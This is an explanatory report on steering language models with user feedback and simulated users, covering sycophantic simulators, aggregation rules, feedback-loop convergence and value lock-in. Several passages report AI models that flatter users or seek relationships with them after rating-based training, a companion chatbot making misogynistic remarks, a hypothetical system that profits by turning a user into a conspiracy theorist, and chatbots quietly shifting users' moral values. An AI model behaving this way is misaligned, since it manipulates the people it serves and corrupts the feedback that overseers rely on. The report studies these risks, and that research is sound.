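Luna reacts much more to whether the assistant is right than to whether the assistant agrees with the user. In some conversations, Luna even corrected the belief it was supposed to hold. A real student with a mistaken idea about fractions will probably be pleased when the homework helper agrees, while Luna would often object. A provider that tested for flattery with simulated users like Luna would expect complaints that real users probably wouldn't make.

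The fault isn't universal. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to disagreement much as people do, but pushed back at least about twice as often. Huang had no human check the labels, and ran the Claude models on only 200 conversations. Still, Zhou and colleagues found that older simulators were too easygoing, while several of Huang's newer ones object too much. The settings differ, but a provider can't apply a fixed correction to simulated results, because the size and even the direction of the error may change with the model.

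### Lost variety and minority views

A simulated community can match a real one's average opinion while losing most of its disagreement. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews evidence that simulated survey answers come close to population averages but miss the true range of views, favour dominant opinions and reduce the variety of opinion within smaller groups. According to *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026), a very large study of "digital twins" (simulations of specific people) found that the twins varied less than the people they simulated on 154 of 164 measures.

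Even a moderate loss of variety can remove nearly all of a minority from a simulation. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers from simulations based on demographic details was 70% of that of real people's answers. If real opinions follow a bell curve, about 46 people in 1,000 hold views more than two standard deviations from the average. At 70% of the real spread, only about 4 in 1,000 simulated people would hold views that extreme. Simulations based on interviews and surveys had 87% of the real spread, which would leave about 22.

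Letting simulated people talk to each other may make this worse. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites several studies in which groups of language models drifted toward consensus, and in which just seeing one another's answers made their opinions more alike. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) sets up a panel of 640 simulated Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and has them debate policy in groups of six. But it notes an earlier finding that simulated partisans drift toward the underlying model's own position, whatever role they are given. Agreement in such a debate could therefore come from the model rather than the arguments, so the debate is a poor replacement for a citizens' panel like Taiwan's.

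Simulators also predict a service's success more accurately for some groups of users than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks. Among Americans, the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% by speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The average gap between simulated and real success rates was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 percentage points compared with 11.7, so a provider relying on the simulation would have misjudged how well the agent served them by more.

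Some of these gaps may be due to chance. The researchers sorted tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, and people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five. But a task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so the simulation may have been more accurate than it seemed. Chance in the simulated runs can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups attempted tasks from the same set.

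### One model family in both roles

Simulated feedback becomes circular when the service and the simulated user come from the same model family. Suppose the homework helper explains an algebra rule wrongly because of a mistake in its training data. A simulated student from the same family may have learned the same mistake and so accept the answer. Training on that reaction reinforces the error. The two models may also favor the same phrasing and rate the same explanations as clear, so the score can rise without any benefit to people.

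*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, warns that agents overfit to quirks of the simulator, and that reported gains may reflect agreement with the evaluator rather than with real users. There is little direct evidence on how much these problems worsen when the agent and the simulated user come from the same model family. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the user. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, and it varied least between runs when GPT-4o also simulated the user. They suggest that a close match between agent and simulated user may make results more stable, but this rests on three runs per model. If they are right, evaluators could easily mistake that stability for reliability.

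Using simulators from several companies should reduce the problem but won't remove faults they all share. Chen found that a simulator from the Chinese company DeepSeek also portrayed non-buyers as too interested, and suspects the cause is training models to be helpful and engaged, which nearly every company does.

### Simulation as a screen

Defenders of simulation can accept all this and still argue for using it to narrow down the candidates, with real users making the final choice. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

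A screen can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose a company has 20 versions of the homework helper, of which 4 are real improvements, and the simulation passes 80% of the good versions and 30% of the others (invented figures). On average, 8 versions go on to a live test, and about 3 of them are good. The company avoids 12 live tests and doubles the share of good candidates from 20% to 40%.

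Some results suggest that simulators can do this job. *SimGym* (2026) sends AI shoppers to two versions of an online shop and reports that they reliably predict which way an A/B test will go. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) describes a robot agent that learned to ask simulated users which object they meant. It succeeded on 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 with a real person, although the person's answers averaged 4 words and the simulator's 30. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable gap, but the agent's success rate clearly didn't collapse with a real person.

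*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) found that the simulators that behaved most like users in conversation weren't always the best at reproducing which conversations failed. Training models specifically to simulate users may help. The four purpose-built simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested did worse than most general models, but *MIMESIS* (2026) describes newer ones that score higher than leading general models on tests of how well they imitate people.

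The work of Koster and colleagues remains the best example of screening in simulation followed by a real decision. A company could copy much of their method by training a simulator on its own users' past reactions and checking the simulator's predictions against every A/B test.

Even then, the final test only catches bad versions that the simulation let through, so good versions that it rejected go unnoticed. If the simulated class contains few convincing Spanish speakers, a helper that served them much better might never reach a live test. A company could guard against this by also sending a few randomly chosen rejected versions to real users. It would need enough Spanish speakers in the live test to notice the difference.

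## Whose values the combined feedback represents

Users who react to a live model are only some of the people it affects, and they rarely agree. A company that wants its feedback loop to reflect a community's values has to know whose reactions are missing and have a rule for combining the rest into one update. Changing who reacts or which rule the company uses can change which model ranks first, even if nobody's opinion changes.

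### Who is in the data

Companies usually train on consumers' chats unless the consumers object, but they usually don't train on business customers' chats. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out (*How your data is used to improve model performance*). Anthropic uses consumers' chats if they allow it (*Is my data used for model training?*), but Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that users would have to opt out from September 2025, whereas previously they had to opt in. Whether Google trains on Gemini chats depends on a setting called Keep Activity (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*).

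Meta continuously adds people's conversations with its AI features to its training data. According to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024), only users in Brazil and Europe could opt out at the time, though people elsewhere could delete their chats. In the EU, Meta lets people object to training on their public data, such as posts and comments, according to its *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

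| Service | Ordinary consumer chats | Feedback from someone who has turned training off |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may train on them unless the user opts out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on them unless the user turns the setting off | Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it |
| Gemini | Google trains on them while Keep Activity is on | Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats |

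Under the rules on feedback, people who opt out have no influence unless they click a feedback button such as thumbs-up, which puts them back in the data along with the conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic also exclude business customers unless they send feedback or agree to share data. A nurse who uses a chatbot through a hospital's business account therefore has little say in how the model behaves, although patients may depend on its answers.

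Among the people whose chats a company can use, some are much more likely to give feedback than others. Users first have to find the feedback button. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, examined 32 AI products that ask for feedback. Common problems were tools that were hard to find, unclear wording and little attention to what users would get out of giving feedback.

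*Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, suggests that feedback buttons may appeal more to people who use the service often and know more about AI. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63% were men. The survey dates from May 2023, and the researchers recruited partly on AI forums, so it doesn't show who clicks the buttons today. Sharma and colleagues warn that the conversations people rate on Claude may also differ from typical ones.

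### When one group reacts more often

When only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, as at Meta, small differences in people's readiness to react can decide the result. Suppose 300 of the homework helper's 1,000 students want full solutions and react to 10% of the answers they get, while the other 700 want hints and react to 2%. If every student asks ten questions, the first group will leave 300 reactions and the second 140. The 30% of students who want full solutions will then have supplied 68% of the feedback, and the next version will write out full solutions. A group that reacts five times as often as everyone else needs only slightly more than a sixth of the users to supply most of the feedback.

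The company could count each reaction five times if it comes from a student who wants hints, which would restore the balance to 700 against 300. But it would need to know which students belong to which group and how often each group reacts. Privacy rules can make this harder. Anthropic, for example, separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. Weighting can't help with a group that never reacts, because the group has no reactions to multiply.

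How satisfied people are also affects whether they give feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system that was good 34% of the time according to its ratings, but an estimated 83% of the time after correction. If 83% of users are satisfied, the ratings will show 34% when dissatisfied users are about nine and a half times as likely to respond, which wouldn't be very strange behaviour.

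Morandi and Viswanathan's remedy sorts conversations by topic, estimates the quality of the answers on each topic, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations, not its share of ratings. In tests with simulated raters, their best version was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the plain average was off by 25 to 43. That version required rough figures for how often people give a thumbs-up and how much more common a thumbs-down is. Versions without this information were off by 22 to 33 points. Correcting an estimate of overall quality is also easier than correcting for values, because two students can ask about the same topic and want opposite things.

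### Counting approvals

Even if everyone reacted equally often, counting approvals could favour a harmful answer. Suppose the homework helper starts skipping steps in its explanations. Of 100 students, 60 already know the topic and save a minute each. The other 40 can't follow and lose half an hour each. The new style wins by 60 thumbs-ups to 40 thumbs-downs, although the class saves only 60 minutes in total and loses 1,200.

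*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar hypothetical case. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but very bad for those who need the money. The paper calls the user's income "hidden context" because it affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model.

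### Preference learning as a Borda count

A reward model trained on choices between two responses, like Meta's main one, gives each response a single score. When people disagree, no single set of scores can match everyone's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training then ranks the responses by their Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century:

Borda count of A = average, over the other responses, of the share of people who prefer A

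Suppose 60 students rank a full solution first, a hint followed by the solution second, and a hint alone third. Another 40 rank the hint followed by the solution first, the hint alone second, and the full solution third. The table shows the share of students who prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| Response | Against full solution | Against hint, then solution | Against hint alone | Borda count |
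|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Hint, then solution | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Hint alone | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The hint followed by the solution gets the highest score, although a majority prefers the full solution to each alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of the Borda count, since many people think an option that beats every other head to head should win. Here the Borda winner seems better, because nobody ranks it last and 40 students rank the full solution last.

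But the result depends on an option that no student ranks first. If the company never shows students the hint alone, only two responses remain, and the full solution wins by 60 to 40 even though no student has changed their mind. In a feedback loop, the current model writes the responses that people compare, so the company influences the outcome through the responses its model generates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write an endless variety of responses, and the data change as the model does.

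The Borda count also ignores how much people care. With only two options it is a simple majority vote, so it would favour the explanations that skip steps. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method based only on comparisons between options can always recover the ranking by average benefit. Preference learning does recover it if people's disagreements resemble random noise that is about the same for every response, but it can fail when one answer matters a great deal to a few people, as the information about the Pell Grant does. Asking people how strongly they feel could cause other problems, because people would have a reason to exaggerate and a system that caters to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

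The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can assign any score, so real systems only approximate a Borda count. People give hearts and thumbs-ups to one answer at a time, so these signals are closer to a count of approvals.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates disagreement. They tested this on a dataset that mixed judgments of which response was more helpful with judgments of which was less harmful. Given a safe and a harmful answer to a jailbreak attempt, a standard reward model scored the harmful one higher 25.1% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This is a promising way to detect conflict, but the conflict in the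 test came from two sets of instructions rather than two communities. Judging answers by their lowest scores would also give any group that strongly disliked an answer something close to a veto over it.

### A model for each community

A single model may please nobody. If half the students want 100-word answers and half want 500, a model that aims for the average will write 300 words. Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) call this "preference collapse" in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*. The obvious solution is to give each group its own model or its own weights, as u-DemAI did for age groups.

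The best test of this idea with real people found only a small benefit. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 people, including samples that match the census in Britain and the United States, and concentrates on subjects where people's values conflict. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of these people, from 52 countries, to compare four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary model. The second received a description of the person before each chat. The researchers trained the third on everyone's ratings together, and the fourth on the same ratings with a learned code that identified each person to the model.

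People preferred both versions trained on ratings to the other two, but the version with personal codes was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's ratings. This may be because people with different values ask different questions, so a shared model can partly adapt to them without information about who they are. There may also have been too little data, since the original participants gave an average of only about 46 ratings each. Tastes may also change in two years. The average result could also hide a small group that gained a lot. Frik and colleagues point out that average scores in the original PRISM data hid the preferences of minority groups.

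Kirk and colleagues' result is encouraging for companies that want one model for everyone, but not necessarily for those that rely on clicks. The researchers trained the shared model on a deliberately diverse sample, and the same method might do worse with ratings from whichever users chose to give them.

*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes giving communities more control by letting each one write a profile of its values. Users would choose which profiles to switch on, within basic rules that apply to everybody. Nobody has tested this idea, and Mayer acknowledges that it could create "value-silos" and favour large, well-funded communities. Separate profiles also can't settle questions that people have to answer together. For example, someone would still have to decide whether a homework helper may write essays when a student's profile allows it and the teacher's forbids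 it.

### Support from people who usually disagree

Bridging takes the opposite approach and looks for answers that people on different sides can all accept. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where volunteers write notes to add context to posts. As AI Frontiers describes, a note appears only if people with differing views rate it as helpful. The core of the system is a formula that predicts how rater u will rate note n:

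predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average rating, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The program finds the values that best fit everyone's past ratings, without anyone labeling the raters as left or right. A note normally needs an i_n of at least 0.40 to appear.

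Suppose 1 means helpful, 0 means unhelpful, the average is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. Half of the viewpoint scale's work is then easy to see with raters at +1 and −1. If everyone at +1 likes a note and everyone at −1 dislikes it, the program has to solve

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5, so the formula attributes all the note's support to viewpoint and the note doesn't appear. This holds even if 80% of the raters are at +1, when a simple count would give the note 80% approval. A note that 90% of raters on each side like gets an i_n of 0.4 and just passes.

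If only raters at +1 have seen the note and all of them like it, i_n and f_n only have to add up to 0.5. The program penalizes i_n five times as heavily as f_n, so it sets i_n to only about 0.08. Raters on one side therefore can't get a note published by themselves, however many of them there are.

Bridging offers some protection when one group reacts five times as often, but only if that group differs from the rest along the scale the program has found. Suppose the homework helper's users divide mainly over whether they prefer hints or full solutions, and a tenth of the students on each side speak Spanish. An answer that is useless to every Spanish speaker could still please 90% of each side and pass. Bridging measures agreement rather than truth, so it can also reject an answer because one side refuses to accept a fact.

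*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training language models on such ratings. The models would write notes alongside people, and human raters would decide which notes to publish. Audrey Tang argues in AI Frontiers for using this method, called reinforcement learning from community feedback, in assistants that serve particular communities.

Many people rate the same note in Community Notes, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer, so there are no ratings from people with different viewpoints. A company could show a sample of answers to a varied panel, or train a model to predict how people with different viewpoints would react. Predicted reactions would share the weaknesses of simulated users, which tend to underrepresent disagreement.

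### Principles written with the public

Some companies have asked the public to propose rules for AI rather than react to its answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on one another's proposals. They used Polis, an online tool that finds groups of people who vote alike. The researchers kept the statements with wide support across the groups and turned them into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers during training.

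About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each. The two models did about equally well in language and maths, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and religion.

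OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI found that the participants mostly agreed with the Spec, and it clarified parts of the document where they didn't. But it declined to give its models more freedom to write political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of mass persuasion. That may well have been the right decision, but it means the participants had only an advisory role.

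Neither exercise was a feedback loop, since each consulted people once. Written principles have an advantage over clicks because outsiders can read them and check whether the model complies, as Tang argues in AI Frontiers. But they also hide disagreement. Zent and colleagues note critics' complaint that goals such as "helpful, honest, and harmless" are too abstract to object to. A thousand people can vote for impartiality and then disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is impartial. The company's staff or the model must then interpret the principle, and that interpretation can matter more than the wording.

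### People who correct their own chatbots

Users of companion chatbots, which play the role of a friend or partner, often try to correct a chatbot's values themselves. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 77 social media posts about discriminatory remarks by companions and interviewed 20 experienced users. The most common complaint was misogyny. In one post, a companion told a woman that it didn't have to listen to her because she was a woman.

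The researchers identified seven ways people respond. Some delete part of the conversation, ask for a new reply or write a better one themselves. Others give a low rating, reason with the companion, persuade it gently or get angry. People may also edit the character's description or step outside the role-play to object.

These corrections mostly affect one person's copy. One participant found that a companion became gentler after many kind conversations, but made discriminatory remarks again when approached from a new account. Deleting messages often worked only briefly. Participants thought the effects of patient reasoning lasted longer, but the study measured only their impressions of short-term effects. Two of them argued with a companion for hours without success and suffered as a result. So the people whom the chatbot insults do much of the correcting, and the next user may have to repeat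 it.

Low ratings are the main exception, because a company can use them to change the model for everyone. Nine participants gave low ratings, and one explained that other users would benefit if "good users" kept improving the companion. But these ratings are pooled with everyone else's, so people who enjoy a misogynistic character can outvote a woman who objects to it.

### Approval, reflection and mandate

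Someone who approves of an answer might not endorse it after thinking it over. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on ratings made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about the long-term consequences. A better voting rule wouldn't fix this, because it would still combine first impressions.

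The design of feedback buttons makes reflection less likely. *Constraining Participation* found that ChatGPT users couldn't revise a rating if they later learned something new, and that the interface discouraged them from discussing ratings with others. Among the 152 respondents who had sent written feedback, social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Most wanted to improve the system's performance, report a problem or suggest a feature. A thumbs-up on a recipe is weak evidence of how the user thinks AI should treat people.

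Users can give a company authority to act on their values only if they know they are being asked about them, and many don't. Supporters of user feedback can reply, as Tang does, that experts have no mandate either. This is a fair criticism of AI companies, whose unelected staff choose the reward weights and write the constitutions, but it doesn't show that users who give feedback have a mandate.

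Zent and colleagues would rather work with online communities that already have shared norms and ways of settling disputes. Wikipedia's editors fit this description better than ChatGPT's users, who share a product but no common identity or rules. The editors have helped build and audit the models that rate the quality of edits. Members of a community can explain their objections and change their minds, which a thumbs-down doesn't allow. The homework helper's company could hold similar discussions among the students, parents and teachers at each school. If it served 500 schools with one model, though, it would still need a rule for combining the schools' answers.

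## Whether repeated rounds settle, and where

Each release can change the people whose feedback shapes the next one, a problem that even a perfect rule for combining feedback would not solve. Students who use a homework helper that writes out full solutions, for example, may come to expect them. The case for steering by feedback depends on repeated rounds still bringing the model to a stable point that is better than where it started. Researchers have worked out conditions under which this feedback loop settles, but meeting them does little to show whether the stable point is a good one.

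### When retraining settles

The standard theory comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The sensitivity of the data, ε, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. A stable point is a model that already has the lowest error on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal point is the model with the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce.

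Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here γ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and so how clearly the data identify one best model. β is the most that the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change slightly. If β is large, a small shift in the data can move the model a long way. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that product is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

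Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The retrained model then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. A chatbot could similarly alternate between long and short answers if users tired of each kind as soon as they got it.

The theory doesn't fully fit language models, because there is rarely a single model with the lowest error. But *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds similar failures in preference training. If updates are aggressive and most comparisons involve the current model's own answers, the model can oscillate when preferences are cyclic, meaning that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When people rank the answers consistently, it can collapse to an extreme instead. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee convergence.

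### Why a stable point may not be optimal

A stable model fits the data that result from its own use, but another model might lead to data that are easier to fit. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance 75%. A forecast of 83% is too high, because it makes the true chance only about 77%. But it lowers the average squared error from 0.188 to 0.183, because the coin is more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

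A model can therefore be "optimal" in this theory without being good for people. For example, a homework helper could reduce its error by making students' wishes more uniform. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when the sensitivity is low, but neither has to be close to what people wanted before the model influenced them.

### A loop that settles in the wrong place

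A simple example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose the first version of the homework helper has an agreement level of 0, and that students' preferred level is 1 plus s times the current level. The 1 is what they want before the model's agreement has affected them, and s is the sensitivity. Each round, the company copies the students' current preference exactly:

next level = 1 + s × current level

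| Round | Level if s = 0.5 | Level if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 5.37 |
| Long run | Approaches 2 | Grows without limit |

If the company measures error by the squared gap between the preferred and actual levels, γ equals β, so repeated rounds converge when s is less than 1. The stable point is then 1 / (1 − s).

With s = 0.5, the loop settles at 2. Students who are used to that version want exactly 2, so its ratings are excellent. But they originally wanted 1, which the model reached after one round before overshooting. The final version is as far above that original preference as the first version was below it, so by that standard the retraining brought no net improvement.

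Every release along the way would also have won its A/B test, because students using a model at level 1 prefer 1.5. Release checks that compare each version with the last, like those Meta tightened after version 12, could miss the drift entirely. Level 2 is even optimal, since students there get exactly what they want. As with u-DemAI's particles, the loop's settling is not evidence that the result is good.

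### Holding the loop in place

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about loops with the same form as this example, in which the response has a fixed part (the "stable signal") and a part that depends on the current model. Adding a penalty on the model's size can make the loop converge even when the feedback is very strong. With s = 1.2 and a penalty that halves each update, the homework helper would settle at 1.25 instead of growing forever.

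In Hardt's results, retraining preserves the direction of the stable signal but not its size. For example, if clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, suitably controlled retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

As with the KL penalty, the effect depends on the reference point. If the company penalizes distance from its latest release, the loop still settles at 2 when s = 0.5, but more slowly, and it still grows without limit when s = 1.2.

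The ranking can also go wrong if feedback is stronger for some qualities than for others. Suppose students initially want 1 unit of hints and 0.6 of praise, but s is 0.2 for hints and 0.7 for praise. Without a penalty, the loop settles at 1.25 units of hints and 2 of praise. Hardt's equations allow feedback strength to differ between qualities, so the stable point may not preserve the original ranking.

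Another remedy is to mix fixed data into every round. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, using an image generator and simulated users whose tastes drifted toward whatever it produced. When the researchers trained the generator only on images the users picked, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds if the users initially liked airplanes, and cats took over if they initially liked cats. But when 90% of each training batch came from a fixed, balanced collection, the ten types of image stayed roughly equally common in both cases.

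Users' choices hardly affected the result in this stable setup, because they supplied only a tenth of the data. A fixed collection designed to protect four types of image did better. It made up only a third of the data, and each type stayed above its target of 8%. Wei and colleagues' proof of a single stable point applies only when users' choices supply a far smaller share of the data than they did in the experiments. At the settings used, that share is at most about one training example in ten billion.

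The simulated users' tastes moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so the takeover came mostly from repeatedly selecting what they already liked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) had already shown that this can happen even when tastes stay fixed. As expected approval reaches its maximum, the differences in approval between outputs disappear, so the loop can lose variety.

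### How much users change

How much this matters depends on how strongly real people respond to the models they use. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Five minutes with an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had asked for a human. In a 28-day study of 981 participants, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. People may therefore respond much less to a model they use for algebra homework than to one they use for companionship.

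Whether repeated rounds settle, and where, may also depend on the signal. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chatbots that were more or less inclined to seek a relationship. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, a month into the study, the gap was 4 points. Over that month, people became sadder about losing access to the chatbot, especially if it sought a relationship. A service steered by ratings might partly correct itself as the novelty faded, while one steered by signs of attachment could keep becoming more relationship-seeking.

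People may not notice that a chatbot is changing their values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), some chatbots argued for stricter or more lenient moral judgments while others stayed neutral. Participants found the two kinds similarly likable and convincing, so ratings would not have shown which chatbots were changing their values.

### Which preferences should count

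If a model changes what people want, a company has to decide which of their preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant can't respect both her earlier and her present preferences.

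The paper compares eight possible standards and finds that each either rewards questionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Five of them show the main trade-offs.

| Preferences that count | Attraction | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Later changes of mind can't raise the score | Can trap people in old wishes |
| Current, at each moment | Respects the person living through that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
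| Final | People often judge better in hindsight | Excuses any influence that ends in approval |
| Those they would have had without the AI | Allows for natural growth | Gives up on growth that the AI could help with |
| Every version of the person | Requires all versions to prefer the AI's behaviour to inaction | May allow the AI to do nothing |

Bob, another of the paper's characters, shows the danger of using current preferences. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows them to him and gains 100 each time after that, so its total is positive from the third time onward. A system that planned only one step ahead would not show them to Bob, but short-term planning favours clickbait that later destroys users' trust.

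Following a person's initial preferences can be just as harmful. Derek dreams of being a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback is most like using people's final preferences, since people judge an answer after it has had a chance to influence them. Collecting fresh feedback doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

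In the homework helper's loop, the best agreement level is 1 by initial preferences and 2 by final preferences. Someone has to choose between these standards on moral grounds, because there is no mathematical way to settle it. The numbers for Bob could equally describe a student who hates algebra at first and comes to love it, and most people would be glad of that influence.

### The lock-in hypothesis

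A feedback loop could also entrench the beliefs of a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a model can learn people's opinions and repeat them in its answers, making people more confident in them. The next version of the model then learns the strengthened opinions. People double-count their own opinions because they treat the model as an independent source when it is partly repeating what they told it.

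In their mathematical model, one AI and a group of users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes noisy observations, and the users and the AI also learn from each other's estimates. The group fails to find the truth if

number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means considering the other's belief as reliable as one's own. In the simulations, the outcome depended on the number of users multiplied by their trust in the AI and by its trust in them. Groups converged on the truth when this product was 0.9, but every group settled on a false value when it was 1.1. With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to raise the product above 1.

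The formula seems to make lock-in almost certain for a service with millions of users, but the researchers point out that people trust each member of a large group less. If the AI gave its users combined only as much weight as its own observations, lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. The model doesn't show which assumption fits a real chatbot.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 language-model agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debate forum, such as whether population decline would be good for young people. An "authority" summarized everyone's opinions, and the agents updated their own after reading the summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows how lock-in might happen, but it is weak evidence about people because no new facts entered the discussion and the same small model played both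 the agents and the authority.

Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in real users' messages from WildChat. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after all three of the model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the heaviest users, the estimated effect of updates was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. The messages also show what people used a chatbot for, which may differ from what they believed. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and suggest that AI companies run randomized trials.

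### Assistants that hold people back

A model can also slow changes in its users' values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates 1,000 people with personal AI assistants, usually over 10,000 steps. It represents each person's values with 60 numbers, 40 for society-wide values and 20 for local ones. The norms that best suit people's circumstances drift gradually and, in some runs, jump suddenly. People learn from their surroundings and neighbours, but each assistant pulls its user toward an average of that user's past values.

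For one person facing steady change, the distance behind the best norms is

lag = speed of change × (1 + assistant's pull / assistant's learning speed) / person's learning speed

With the simulation's default settings, the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without an assistant. An assistant that learned four times as fast would reduce it to 0.05.

After a very large jump, people whose assistants had little influence on them recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had strong influence stayed far behind. The second group also kept using their assistants heavily, because their trust depended on whether the assistant matched them, not on whether either matched the world. The researchers call this a "trust trap", and flattery would deepen it by hiding any mismatch. If institutions also follow people's current values, the norms change more slowly.

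The researchers propose weakening the assistant's influence when its user falls behind. This worked in the simulation because the program had information about the best norms that no company has. The simulation also counts fitting those norms as a benefit, although the researchers acknowledge that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

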